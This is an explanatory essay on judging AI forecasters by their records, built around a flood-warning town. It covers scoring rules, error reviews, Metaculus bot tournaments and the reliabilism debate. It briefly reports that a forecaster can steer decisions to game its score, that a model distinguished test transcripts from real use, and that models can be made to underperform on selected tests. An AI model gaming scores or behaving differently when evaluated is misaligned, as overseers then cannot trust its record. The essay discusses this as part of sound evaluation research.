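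The advantage comes from the term q(1 − q) in the expected Brier score, where q is the true chance. In ordinary forecasting the river determines this term, but here the forecaster can lower it by steering the town towards the more predictable repair. This behaviour can arise without any dishonest intention, because a developer who tried many systems and kept the one with the best score would tend to select it.

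Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule avoids this problem, even if the town sometimes chooses at random. Dividing each score by the probability of the chosen action does avoid it, a method they credit to Chen and colleagues (2011). Like the correction for the sluice, this method requires that the probabilities are known and that every action has some chance of being chosen. The table shows the expected scores, where lower is better.

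| How the town chooses and scores | Honest forecasts (50%, 25%) | False forecasts (20%, 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the forecasts, ordinary Brier score | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Chooses at random one time in three, ordinary Brier score | 0.240 | 0.213 |
| Chooses at random one time in three, score divided by the probability of the choice | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Boeken and colleagues describe two other remedies. One is to reward the forecaster if the wall lasts. The forecaster then gains by steering the town to the better repair, but has no reason to state accurate probabilities, since forecasts of 90% and 10% would lead to the same choice as forecasts of 50% and 25%. Adding a small amount of an ordinary proper score corrects the forecast for the chosen repair, if the town knows the smallest possible difference in value between two repairs.

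The other remedy is to leave out q(1 − q) and score only how far the forecasts are from the true frequencies. The town needs at least two cases of each action to estimate those frequencies, so it can easily do this for a sluice that operators use every week but cannot for a wall that it repairs once.

### Why withholding action is often unethical

The random draw that made the sluice forecasts testable did serious harm. The river flooded on 12 of the 20 days when the sluice stayed shut. With the sluice open, the chance of a flood would have been 5% a day, or about one flood over those 20 days, so the test caused roughly 11 extra floods in the town. A hospital that withheld an effective treatment from patients its system had flagged would likewise be harming those patients to improve its records.

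Random choice is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the action helps, or when it can't be provided to everyone who needs it. A town with one pump crew and two equally threatened districts can draw lots between them without protecting fewer people. The officer can also randomise on evenings when the cost of opening the sluice is about equal to the expected benefit, since either choice is reasonable. If the two are equal at a forecast of 10%, however, the officer will learn how reliable the system's 10% forecasts are, but not its 60% forecasts.

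For the most serious warnings, the town can test forecasts of something its own actions don't affect, such as the height of the river above the sluice, if the gauge is far enough upstream. Engineers can then calculate how much water would have reached the bridge. Short forecast horizons help for the same reason. Boeken and colleagues mention a preregistered study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used short horizons so that unforeseen policy changes would have little time to affect the outcome.

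Accidents can also supply evidence that would be wrong to create on purpose. If the sluice jams, the town observes a shut day that nobody chose. Those days are comparable to the rest only if jams are unrelated to the weather. If storm debris causes most jams, they will fall on the worst days and make the system appear to understate the risk.

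## Error reviews

On 80 days of the wet winter, forecaster B gave a 10% chance of a flood, and the river flooded on eight of them. Each flood surprised the town, but eight in 80 is the rate a 10% forecast implies. Well-calibrated 90% forecasts are also wrong one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence about the forecaster. The log of a single case can be stronger evidence. If it shows that the system read 38 mm of rain as 3.8 mm, the town has found a definite fault, whether or not the river flooded.

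An error review is a fixed procedure for examining settled predictions to find out why they went wrong or right. It has five steps:

1. Choose the cases by a rule written beforehand. The town might take every large surprise, meaning a day when the system gave the actual outcome 20% or less, plus a random sample of 30 successes.
2. Show the first reviewer each case without its outcome, where possible. The reviewer notes any faults and writes down a probability for the same question.
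3. Reveal the outcome and classify the cause of the error, if there was one.
4. Propose a correction, and state which future forecasts it would change and in which direction.
5. Run the corrected and uncorrected versions side by side on later predictions, and keep the correction only if it improves the score.

The reviewer can compare the failures with the sample of successes. Suppose the system used an out-of-date gauge reading in 12 of 20 surprises. If it also used one in 18 of the 30 successes, the rate is 60% in both groups, and the comparison gives no evidence that out-of-date readings caused the surprises. If it used one in only three of the successes, the town would have good reason to fix the fault. The reviewer may also find other faults in the successes, as on 14 November, when the forecast was right but the hypothesis was wrong.

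### Classifying the cause

| Cause | Flood example | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The system used every available reading correctly and gave 10%. The river flooded. | None |
| Missing information | The tributary was already rising, but the system had no reading from it. | Add a gauge. |
| Wrong base rate | The system started from the ten-year rate of 3% in a winter when floods came on 20% of days. | Use the rate for similar seasons. |
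| Wrong mechanism | The system had the tributary reading but assumed that only the main channel mattered. | Revise the model of the river. |
| Arithmetic or logic | The system added 38 mm and 25 mm of rain and got 53 mm. | Do the sum with a calculator program. |
| Misread question | The system gave the chance of 4 m at noon, not at any time of day. | Restate the question before forecasting. |
| Wrongly settled question | The gauge failed at 3.9 m, and the clerk recorded "no flood" although the river later reached 4.2 m. | Correct the record, not the system. |

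One error often leads to others. A system that misreads the question, for example, will also look up the wrong base rate. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) therefore marks only the first error in each failed analysis. Its five error classes follow the order of the work, from misunderstanding the task to drawing an unsupported conclusion. The models' most common first error was choosing the wrong method on simple descriptive tasks and misjudging how the variables were related on harder ones.

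Any such list reflects its author's choices. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) separates the classes that researchers assign from the underlying faults, which nobody observes directly, and notes that one correction often addresses several classes. For example, a gauge on the tributary could supply a missing reading and also expose a wrong mechanism. The town can therefore act before it has classified every borderline case.

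An error review needs to check whether two reviewers would classify a case the same way. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three language models judged whether other models had correctly explained how some information affected a forecast, and all three agreed in 78.3% of cases. Sorting questions by subject is easier. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Claude and GPT-4o agreed on the subject of 87.9% of 568 forecasting questions. Agreement shows that reviewers can apply the classes consistently, but reviewers who make the same mistakes will also agree.

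### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician performs a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the physician's thinking more highly when told the operation had succeeded than when told the patient had died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. A flood officer who leaves the sluice shut on a 5% forecast will probably also be judged more harshly if the river floods.

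Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff and Beyth, in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), asked people to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the outcomes they believed had happened.

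A dated record prevents false memories of a forecast, because anyone can look up the stated probability. But a reviewer who knows that the event happened may still think the probability should have been higher. Hiding the outcome until the reviewer has committed to a probability prevents this. For example, if a system gave a flood a 10% chance, and a reviewer who saw only the readings available at the time also says 10%, the later flood gives little reason to call the forecast careless.

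Hiding the outcome of an event such as a flood is hard when the reviewers are local and remember it. Using a reviewer from elsewhere may help, as may mixing surprises with successful predictions so that the selection of a case doesn't reveal its outcome. An AI reviewer's training data may include the outcome, and then it can't be hidden.

Researchers who use AI reviewers often deliberately give them the correct answer. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro another model's failed attempts, each with the correct answer, and had it describe where each attempt went wrong. Gemini then grouped its descriptions into seven classes, which the researchers reworked by hand. Giving the reviewer the answer is reasonable for questions that have one correct answer. But the fact that a flood happened doesn't show that the correct forecast was 100%, so an AI reviewer told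 to find the mistake in a sound forecast may invent one.

### The excuses of failed experts

People who review their own forecasts tend to make the opposite mistake and find no fault. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and recorded how they explained their failures. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power said they were almost right, because the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said only the timing was off. The table applies five of the excuses to the flood system.

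| Excuse | Flood version | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost right" | "The river reached 3.95 m." | The 4.0 m threshold, and a rule for counting close calls on both sides of it |
| "Only the timing was off" | "The flood came two days later." | The date, with a separate forecast for the whole week |
| "Something outside interfered" | "Nobody could have foreseen the landslide." | A list of events that would void the forecast |
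| "It was the right mistake" | "A false alarm is better than a missed flood." | The cost of each error, kept apart from the probability |
| "Unlikely things happen" | "We did say 10%, not zero." | A calibration check on all the 10% forecasts |

These excuses are sometimes true, but experts use them mainly for failures and seldom say they were almost wrong when they were right. Reviewing the sample of successes corrects for this. If the river peaked between 3.9 and 4.0 m on three days when the system wrongly predicted a flood, and between 4.0 and 4.1 m on three days when it correctly predicted one, close calls have helped the system as often as they have hurt it.

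Excusing a forecast because only its timing was wrong is especially lenient when the event is common. If floods occur on 20% of days and the days are independent, the chance of at least one flood in a given week is 1 − 0.8⁷ = 79%. A forecaster who got credit for any flood within a week would usually be counted as right even if they named days at random.

### What reviews of AI forecasters have found

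Reviewers often attribute errors to missing information. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) examined the largest errors of a system that forecasts whether announced company takeovers will go through. They attributed most of these errors to missing information, not faulty reasoning. They had switched off web search to prevent leakage, which also kept out some legitimate news. Hindsight bias may lead reviewers to blame missing information too often, because a reviewer who knows that a deal collapsed can often find a document that would have warned of it.

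False information may harm a model's forecasts more than missing information. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tested how well models recalled past facts related to a question. Facts that a model recalled confidently but incorrectly were the main source of disagreement between its forecasts and market prices, ahead of facts it lacked. Disagreement with a market is an imperfect measure of error, since the market can be wrong too.

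Developers in Metaculus's bot tournaments report many errors that have little to do with judgement. Metaculus scores each bot against its rivals, and it reports that the ten highest-placed bots averaged between 13 and 19 points a question in spring 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake about units, about what a top-ten bot gains on five questions, and lost about 150 more by missing ten questions. Metaculus reports that another developer lost roughly $500 in prize money because of an undetected fault in how their bot handled a rare question format.

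In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026*, 37 developers describe what they learned. One lost 90 points because the bot didn't assume that the event it was forecasting hadn't happened yet. Another found that many of the bot's mistakes came from lacking the latest value of a figure or underestimating how much it could vary. A third added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions, after which the bot answered 50% to everything without warning.

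Several of these faults belong to none of the seven classes, because the model's forecast was lost or altered before it was recorded. The most common is a failure of the "parser", the program that extracts the number from the model's text. A parser fault affected many bots in the second quarter of 2025, and Metaculus relaunched eight multiple-choice questions because of it. A town that uses a language model should add a class for such failures, since they look like bad forecasts but need a software fix.

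Reasoning errors also persist. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, basic misinterpretations, such as miscalculated percentages and wrong time periods, made up 25% to 50% of small models' failures. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that forecasting agents still sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much, or fail to read web pages that people can read. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that accuracy varied greatly with a question's subject and wording, so a review should count errors separately for each type of question.

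### Whether reviewing improves the forecasts

The evidence from tournaments on whether reviewing helps is mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 66% of the prize winners in autumn 2025 had reviewed their bots' output by hand. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covered 29 winners and only ten non-winners, so it offers a weak comparison. The following season, Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* found a correlation of 0.00 between manual review and average score among 37 bots. The correlation with average score was −0.07 for having a language model criticise its own forecasts.

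With 37 bots, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.32 to 0.32. Developers of weak bots may also review errors more because they have more to fix, which would hide a benefit. Nobody randomly assigned developers to review errors, so these surveys can't settle whether reviewing helps.

A lesson from one season can easily fail in the next. Among the autumn winners, score had a correlation of 0.48 with setting a maximum and minimum for forecasts and 0.38 with rigorous use of base rates. In spring, across a broader group of bots, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.02. Metaculus tested 33 features that season, and none had a statistically significant link to score after correction for the number of tests.

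### Corrections that fit noise

A correction to a single system can also be based on a pattern that arose by chance. When forecaster B gave a 60% chance of flooding, the river flooded on nine of ten rain days but only three of ten snow days. If weather made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But a reviewer who tried 20 unrelated ways of dividing the days would find at least one such split by chance about a third of the time.

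If the pattern is real, changing the forecasts to 90% for rain and 30% for snow lowers the Brier score by an average of 0.09 per rainy or snowy day. If the true chance is 60% in both kinds of weather, the change raises the score by the same amount. The town found the pattern in the old record, so it can't use that record to test whether the pattern is real. It has to compare the original and changed forecasts next winter.

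A more cautious correction moves the forecast only part of the way toward the observed flood rate. Suppose the town treats the system's 10% forecast as worth 50 days of evidence, containing five floods. If one flood occurs in the next five days with that forecast, the observed rate for those days is 20%, but the new estimate is (5 + 1)/(50 + 5), or 10.9%.

Metaculus's work on prompts shows why a revised prompt needs a live test. Wilson built a program that searched for better instructions for GPT-4.1. The resulting prompt beat the original when scored against the Metaculus community's forecasts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it did worse in live use, averaging 2.76 points a question against 4.71 for the original over about 350 questions. The community's forecasts may have been a poor target, or the old questions may have differed from the new ones. Wilson also found, tentatively,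 that a prompt tuned for one model worked for others from the same company but less well for other companies' models.

Making several changes at once makes it hard to tell which one hurt performance. One developer in the spring survey came 20th with a simple bot, added at least five new features for the next season without testing each one, and fell to about 63rd.

### Giving the record back to the system

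The town can show the system its own record instead of correcting the system by hand. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "report cards" for 11 language models. The models answered questions from five collections, covering medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university examinations. Another model graded each answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Each model's report card listed its most common grade in each collection. The model then read its card and predicted its grade on a new question before answering.

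The smaller models often predicted their grades no better than chance without a report card. Having one raised a model's accuracy by as much as 55 percentage points, averaged over the collections. Training small models on their past grades raised one model's accuracy by an average of 52 points but slightly lowered another's. Report cards often didn't help on scientific programming, where the researchers suspect the judge wasn't capable enough to grade the answers.

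The models could have made this gain without learning to recognise which individual questions they would get wrong. If a model gets "bad" on 90% of mathematics questions, it can be right 90% of the time by predicting "bad" for every mathematics question. The card acts as a base rate for each subject, and within a subject the model may be no better informed than forecaster A. Knowing the base rates can still help. If B's card listed floods on 90% of its rain days and 30% of its snow days, B could stop giving both a 60% chance of flooding.

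Developers can go beyond reviewing errors by training a model on settled questions. They give the model an old question with the information available at the time, score its forecast against the outcome, and adjust the model to make better-scoring forecasts more likely. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes Foresight-32B, a small model trained this way. It had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.179 on Metaculus questions not used in its training, while a much larger model without such training scored 0.211. Foresight-32B also reached first place on a live sports leaderboard. Some other results come only from private backtests, where leakage is harder to rule out.

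Jajal and colleagues combined training with error reviews. For each of 1,244 past takeovers, an AI reviewer that knew the outcome described which early signs had proved informative. A second model used this description to write the analysis a good forecaster could have produced at the time, citing only documents already available. They trained GPT-4o on these analyses and tested it on 404 later takeovers. They scored its forecasts with a version of the Brier score in which good and bad outcomes for shareholders each count for half.

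| System | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without training | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o with its probabilities recalibrated | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o trained without the reviews | 0.183 |
| GPT-4o trained with the reviews | 0.151 |

Nearly all the gain over the untrained model came from better calibration. By Murphy's decomposition, the trained model was no better at separating risky takeovers from safe ones, though Jajal and colleagues caution that their measure is coarse.

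Their method also limits how much the model learns from any one outcome. Suppose a takeover fails, but the market's estimate of that risk was only 10% a week after the announcement. The training target for a forecast made on the day of the announcement is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 100% = 73%, rather than 100%. The market estimate's weight shrinks to zero for forecasts made closer to the outcome. When they trained on outcomes alone, the score worsened from 0.151 to 0.181, nearly as much as when they left out the reviews.

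### Letting a model review itself

A model that reviews its own forecasts may repeat the error it should catch. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, fresh copies of a model greatly overrated the repairs other copies had made. Using several models or prompts doesn't guarantee independence either. One developer in the spring survey found that their bot had made the same "very silly assumption" in all its supposedly separate forecasts.

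Suppose a reviewer shares half of a forecaster's errors. If it finds none of those and 80% of the rest, it finds only 40% of the total, and the forecaster can't detect the errors the reviewer misses either. A reviewer from another company may share fewer errors, but models trained on much of the same text can still share misconceptions. Ashley and colleagues faced this problem because their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded its own answers and those of other Llama models. They repeated the test with a judge from OpenAI and got similar results.

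The town can test a reviewer by planting faults. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) altered forecasts of numerical series by adding false trends, shifts and spikes, or by stretching or compressing the curve. The language models reliably spotted false trends but struggled with stretched or compressed forecasts, and a human evaluator beat every model on every kind of fault. Those models are now old, so the town should test its own reviewer. It could change 38 mm to 3.8 mm in ten old entries, mix them with unaltered ones, and count how many altered entries the reviewer finds and how many unaltered ones it wrongly flags.

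## Whether a good record justifies relying on a system nobody understands

Suppose that the flood system has a good record and that reviews have removed its worst faults, but nobody can explain how it turns gauge readings into a probability. The argument for relying on it anyway has four premises:

1. Reliability is a success rate in a stated class of cases.
2. A well-kept record estimates that rate.
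3. The next case belongs to the same class, and the system has not changed.
4. If so, people can rely on the next forecast without knowing the mechanism behind it.

Philosophers call the view behind this argument reliabilism. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, people can trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. After a good cup, the next one is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if an unreliable machine made the first cup by luck.

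### Which success rate applies

One case can belong to several classes with different success rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attend but only 10 pay for. Nine of the ten boy scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if he counts as a member of the crowd, 10% if he counts as a scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the numbers give the answer away. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, so if only 10 people paid, the one person in both groups must be among them. The puzzle works if 11 people paid.)

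Forecaster B's 20 forecasts of 60% raise the same difficulty. The river flooded on nine of the ten rain days and three of the ten snow days. If heavy rain now falls on melting snow for the first time, B's record supports 60%, 90% or 30%, depending on whether the day is compared with all 20 days, the rain days or the snow days. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable data, but that does not settle the choice here because neither the rain days nor the snow days are a subset of the other. The right figure may be above 90%, because rain speeds up melting and the river could get more water than from either source alone. A hydrologist would know this from how rain and snowmelt cause floods, but B's record cannot show it because it includes no such days.

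In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that other definitions of probability besides frequency, including degree of belief, lead to their own versions of the reference class problem. Many people regard it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when a system makes many predictions. Suppose a second system gives 90% on B's ten rain days and 30% on the ten snow days. Both systems are calibrated over all 20 days. But the ten days with the second system's higher forecast can be checked separately, and nine floods in those ten days are strong evidence against B's 60%. The town can correct B on those days and look for the next large disagreement. This process must end, as the correction of subgroups does, and by then the two systems cannot differ much on many days. They can still differ about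 a single unusual day, and no data will show which is right.

The town decides every evening, so it mainly needs a policy that works well over many evenings, and a good record can justify such a policy. The argument is weaker for a prisoner whose parole depends on a single prediction, because the system may be right about most prisoners and still have misclassified him.

The choice of class also complicates the natural rule of following whichever party is more reliable when two disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that whether a doctor or a diagnostic system is more reliable can depend on the level of detail at which they are compared. For example, the system might be right more often across all patients, while the doctor is right more often with children.

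### What the record guarantees

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the standard statistical guarantee for a test record. It requires that testers fix the system first and then draw N cases at random from the same source as the future cases. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed success rate differs from the true one by more than δ is then at most

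2e^(−2Nδ²).

With 300 cases, the chance that the estimated error rate is off by 10 percentage points or more is at most 0.5%. The estimate is therefore good when its conditions hold, but the guarantee doesn't cover cases from another source, cases chosen because the system fails on them, or a system that has changed. Lee and colleagues list malicious attacks among the challenges for AI forecasting, and a person who profits from false alarms could look for inputs that cause them.

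A success rate also counts all errors equally. The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that one error can be serious enough to end people's trust in a system even if it hardly changes the success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) gives the example of a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspect and then picks out an innocent person. Durán replies that people should run the program again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic, and they should find out which of their reasons for trusting the program was faulty. If it doesn't recur, they may treat it as bad luck and keep their opinion of the program.

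This test is too lenient for language models, whose answers vary from run to run. A model that makes a serious error on a question 10% of the time will probably answer it correctly on the second run, even though the fault is still there. It is better to weigh the harm from serious errors in the decision itself, which also determines how much evidence the town needs.

### When only the mechanism gives a warning

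Knowing how a system works can reveal that past cases are a poor guide to the next one, as the first Ariane 5 launch shows. The rocket's guidance software included modules that had worked properly in Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software failed to convert the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number because the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The rocket veered off course, broke up and self-destructed. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the limit if none of them reached it. An engineer who read the code and knew the new flight path could have foreseen the failure, and Durán writes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have detected it.

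Monitoring is a poor substitute in such cases because it can detect a problem only after the system has made errors. The cumulative-sum alarm would take about 120 wet-winter days to detect the new dam, and a rocket launch allows no second attempt.

But people can often get the warning without understanding the whole system. The town's engineers know that the dam will change how rain affects the river. To find out whether this will spoil the forecasts, they can alter the upstream rainfall input and see how strongly the system relies on it. In the cyclone experiment, a list of the training data would have been enough warning, because it would have shown that one version was trained without any strong cyclones.

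Inspecting a system sometimes reveals a fault that nobody would have thought to test for. Grote and colleagues describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It could have an excellent record as long as the wolves were photographed in snow and the huskies elsewhere, but anyone who knew about the shortcut could predict that it would fail on a husky in snow. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues for this reason that accuracy isn't enough for a model to provide knowledge. The model must also use the right features, so that it would still be correct if circumstances were somewhat different.

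A system that can recognise tests is harder to judge from its record, because it may behave differently when tested than in later use. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They also cite work showing that developers can train or instruct models to do badly on selected tests. They accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden objectives.

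### Computational reliabilism and its critics

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism to justify trust in computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. They list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Unlike Goldman's theory, theirs requires people to show that their methods are reliable, so a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it.

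In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) writes that reliability is a system's tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, "not merely a matter of track record." He looks for evidence of that tendency in the system's technical performance, its connection to established science and its acceptance after open debate and testing.

Durán's main example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. They reported an AUROC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 photographs. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, but AUROC measures how well a program ranks cases, not how many it classifies correctly. He argues that the program gives no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal, because it has no connection to accounts of crime in social science, psychology and law.

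A defender of prediction records could reach the same verdict for a different reason. About 40% of the photographs showed people who had been convicted or were wanted, so they did not represent people in the street. If a program correctly classified 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, only about 16% of the people it flagged in a crowd with 1% criminals would be criminals. A record from the intended use would have shown this problem, but collecting one could have harmed many innocent people. Scientific knowledge can give a reason to reject such a program before anyone tries it.

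Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with reported success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure, since the doctors might have been wrong, but the drop was a reason not to assume the American record would hold in other countries.

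Critics doubt that external evidence of this kind is enough. Grote and colleagues object that a history of use and the trust of experts count as evidence only where a field already has sound standards for using such systems. Courts and hospitals are still arguing about those standards, so the theory may presuppose the standards it is meant to provide. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that a device's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. Eamon Duede, whose work Grote and colleagues discuss, argues that people trust scientific instruments partly because they can assess the procedure inside them, which they can't do with an opaque model.

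Doctors already rely on treatments they don't fully understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that something works can matter more than explaining how it works.

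However, the evidence for a drug usually comes from randomized trials, which measure what happens when doctors use it. A prediction record shows whether forecasts were right but doesn't measure whether they led people to make better decisions. Grote and colleagues say a randomized trial of the decisions would ideally settle that question for AI in hospitals, although such trials have methodological problems.

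Defenders of interpretable models would avoid the problem by building systems that people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that explanations added to an opaque model can be wrong, and that opaque models aren't necessarily more accurate. Konrad and colleagues cite supporting evidence that COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, did no better than a model with two features.

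The town could test the claim by scoring a simple formula on the same days as the AI system. Suppose the AI system lowers costs by 4 units a winter compared with the formula, but each winter also brings a 5% chance of a change in conditions. Engineers would foresee the effect of this change on the formula, but would discover its effect on the AI system only after 60 units of damage. That risk adds an average of 3 units a winter, so the AI system is still slightly better. If the chance is 10%, the risk adds 6 units and the formula is better. The town should therefore value interpretability more where conditions change often or a failure would do great damage.

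### The surgeon and the open box

Konrad and colleagues call it the "open-box fallacy" to demand that an explanation of a model's internals decide whether anyone may use it. They compare AI systems with surgeons. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw a surgeon's licence, and don't need a theory of her brain before letting her operate.

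The analogy supports relying on institutions as well as records, but it has limits. A supplier can replace an AI system overnight, whereas a surgeon remains the same person. Different surgeons also make different mistakes, while a fault in one AI system can affect every hospital that uses it. An AI system may therefore have to be withdrawn much faster than a surgeon would be.

Konrad and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Basu and colleagues in a clinical setting to show that understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it. The researchers could detect information about hazards in the model's internal signals 53 percentage points more often than its answers reflected it. This is evidence against authorizing a model merely because its internals contain the right information. But it also suggests that inspection could be useful, because a hospital could use the internal signals to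 trigger an alarm for hazards that the answers miss, provided that they don't cause too many false alarms.

### From a record to a decision

Whether a record is good enough depends on the decision. As in the sandbag example, the officer should protect the town when the chance of a flood, p, is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If a day's protection costs 1 unit and fully prevents a loss of L units, that means when

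p > 1/L.

The table shows what each forecaster would have cost the town over the 100 days of the wet winter if the officer had followed this rule.

| Forecasts used | L = 20 (protect above 5%) | L = 4 (protect above 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 100 | 80 |
| Forecaster B | 100 | 52 |
| Forecaster C | 180 | 52 |
| None, with the better of "always protect" and "never protect" | 100 | 80 |
| Perfect forecasts | 20 | 20 |

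When L is 4, B and C are equally useful, even though C is badly calibrated, because both put the same 20 days above the threshold. When L is 20, C is worse than no forecaster because it gave eight floods a 0% chance. Recalibrating C's 0% forecasts to 10% would lower the total from 180 to 100.

B has the best Brier score of the three, but it saves nothing when L is 20. Its lowest forecast is 10%, so the officer protects the town every day, as she would have done without B. B's forecasts affect her decisions only when 1/L is between 10% and 60%, which means L is between about 1.7 and 10. When L is higher, the town needs a system that can identify days when the risk is very low.

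The officer should also allow for uncertainty in the record. If L is 8, the threshold is 12.5%, so she leaves the town unprotected on the 80 days when B forecast 10%. This saved 16 units over the winter compared with protecting it every day. But if the days are independent, eight floods in 80 days are compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. At that rate, the same policy would cost about 40 units more than daily protection.

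The more serious an error would be, the more evidence is needed. If L is 1,000, leaving the town unprotected is worthwhile only when the chance of a flood is below 0.1%. By the rule of 3/n, it would take about 3,000 independent days with such a forecast and no flood to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low.

### When the system should not answer

A system can also abstain, leaving a case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the answers but also fewer answers. Researchers call the share of cases answered "coverage", a different meaning from the coverage of a prediction set. In the table, each winter forecast is converted to a call of "flood" or "no flood", with the probability of the more likely outcome as the confidence.

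| Confidence required | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 days, 20% wrong | 100 days, 16% wrong | 100 days, 16% wrong |
| 85% | No answers | 80 days, 10% wrong | 100 days, 16% wrong |
| 95% | No answers | No answers | 80 days, 10% wrong |

A states the same confidence every day, so any threshold makes it answer all the questions or none. B and C can both reach an error rate of 10% by answering on 80 days, but at different thresholds. A user who required 95% confidence from C would expect at most 5% of its answers to be wrong, but 10% would be. The town should therefore use the record to set the threshold instead of assuming that the stated confidence is accurate.

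The best threshold also depends on how much of a burden a referral is. If an error counts as a loss of 1 unit, asking a hydrologist counts as a loss of 0.15, and the hydrologist is always right, the system should refer a case whenever its chance of being wrong is above 15%. B would then refer the 20 days at 60%, losing 3 units, and make eight errors on the rest, for a total loss of 11 units. The loss would be 16 units if it referred nothing and 15 if it referred everything. Researchers use "complementarity" for cases where a person and a system do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats this as one indicator of reliability.

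However, all eight of B's remaining errors are missed floods. The error rate is only 10%, but 40% of the winter's floods would still arrive on days when the system had confidently predicted "no flood". When missed floods are much worse than false alarms, the officer should use the 1/L rule to decide which days need protection.

A confidence threshold also fails when a system is confidently wrong about something new, as the forecasts of Hurricane Lee were. The town can add a rule that the system must not answer when the river, the rainfall or the snow is outside the range in its record. The rule should also cover combinations that are not in the record, because on the first day of heavy rain on melting snow, each measurement might be within its usual range.

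### Authorization for one use

A record from one use is weak evidence about another, even when the tasks look similar. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped business consultants with many tasks. On one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. Konrad and colleagues therefore propose authorizing a particular use of a model, not the model as a whole. For example, the town might authorize version 2.3 to advise on flood alerts at the bridge but not to operate the sluice.

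Their standard for such decisions, Verification Coverage, has six parts, each scored 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if it isn't.

| Part | Question | Flood-warning example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | How much of the real use is within the authorized domain? | The town counts how often staff use the system for other rivers. |
| Verifier Strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | The bridge gauge settles each forecast within a day. |
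| Monitoring Maturity | Will anyone detect failures and drift after release? | An analyst updates the cumulative-sum alarm every morning. |
| Accountability Clarity | Who is responsible? | The flood officer signs each decision. |
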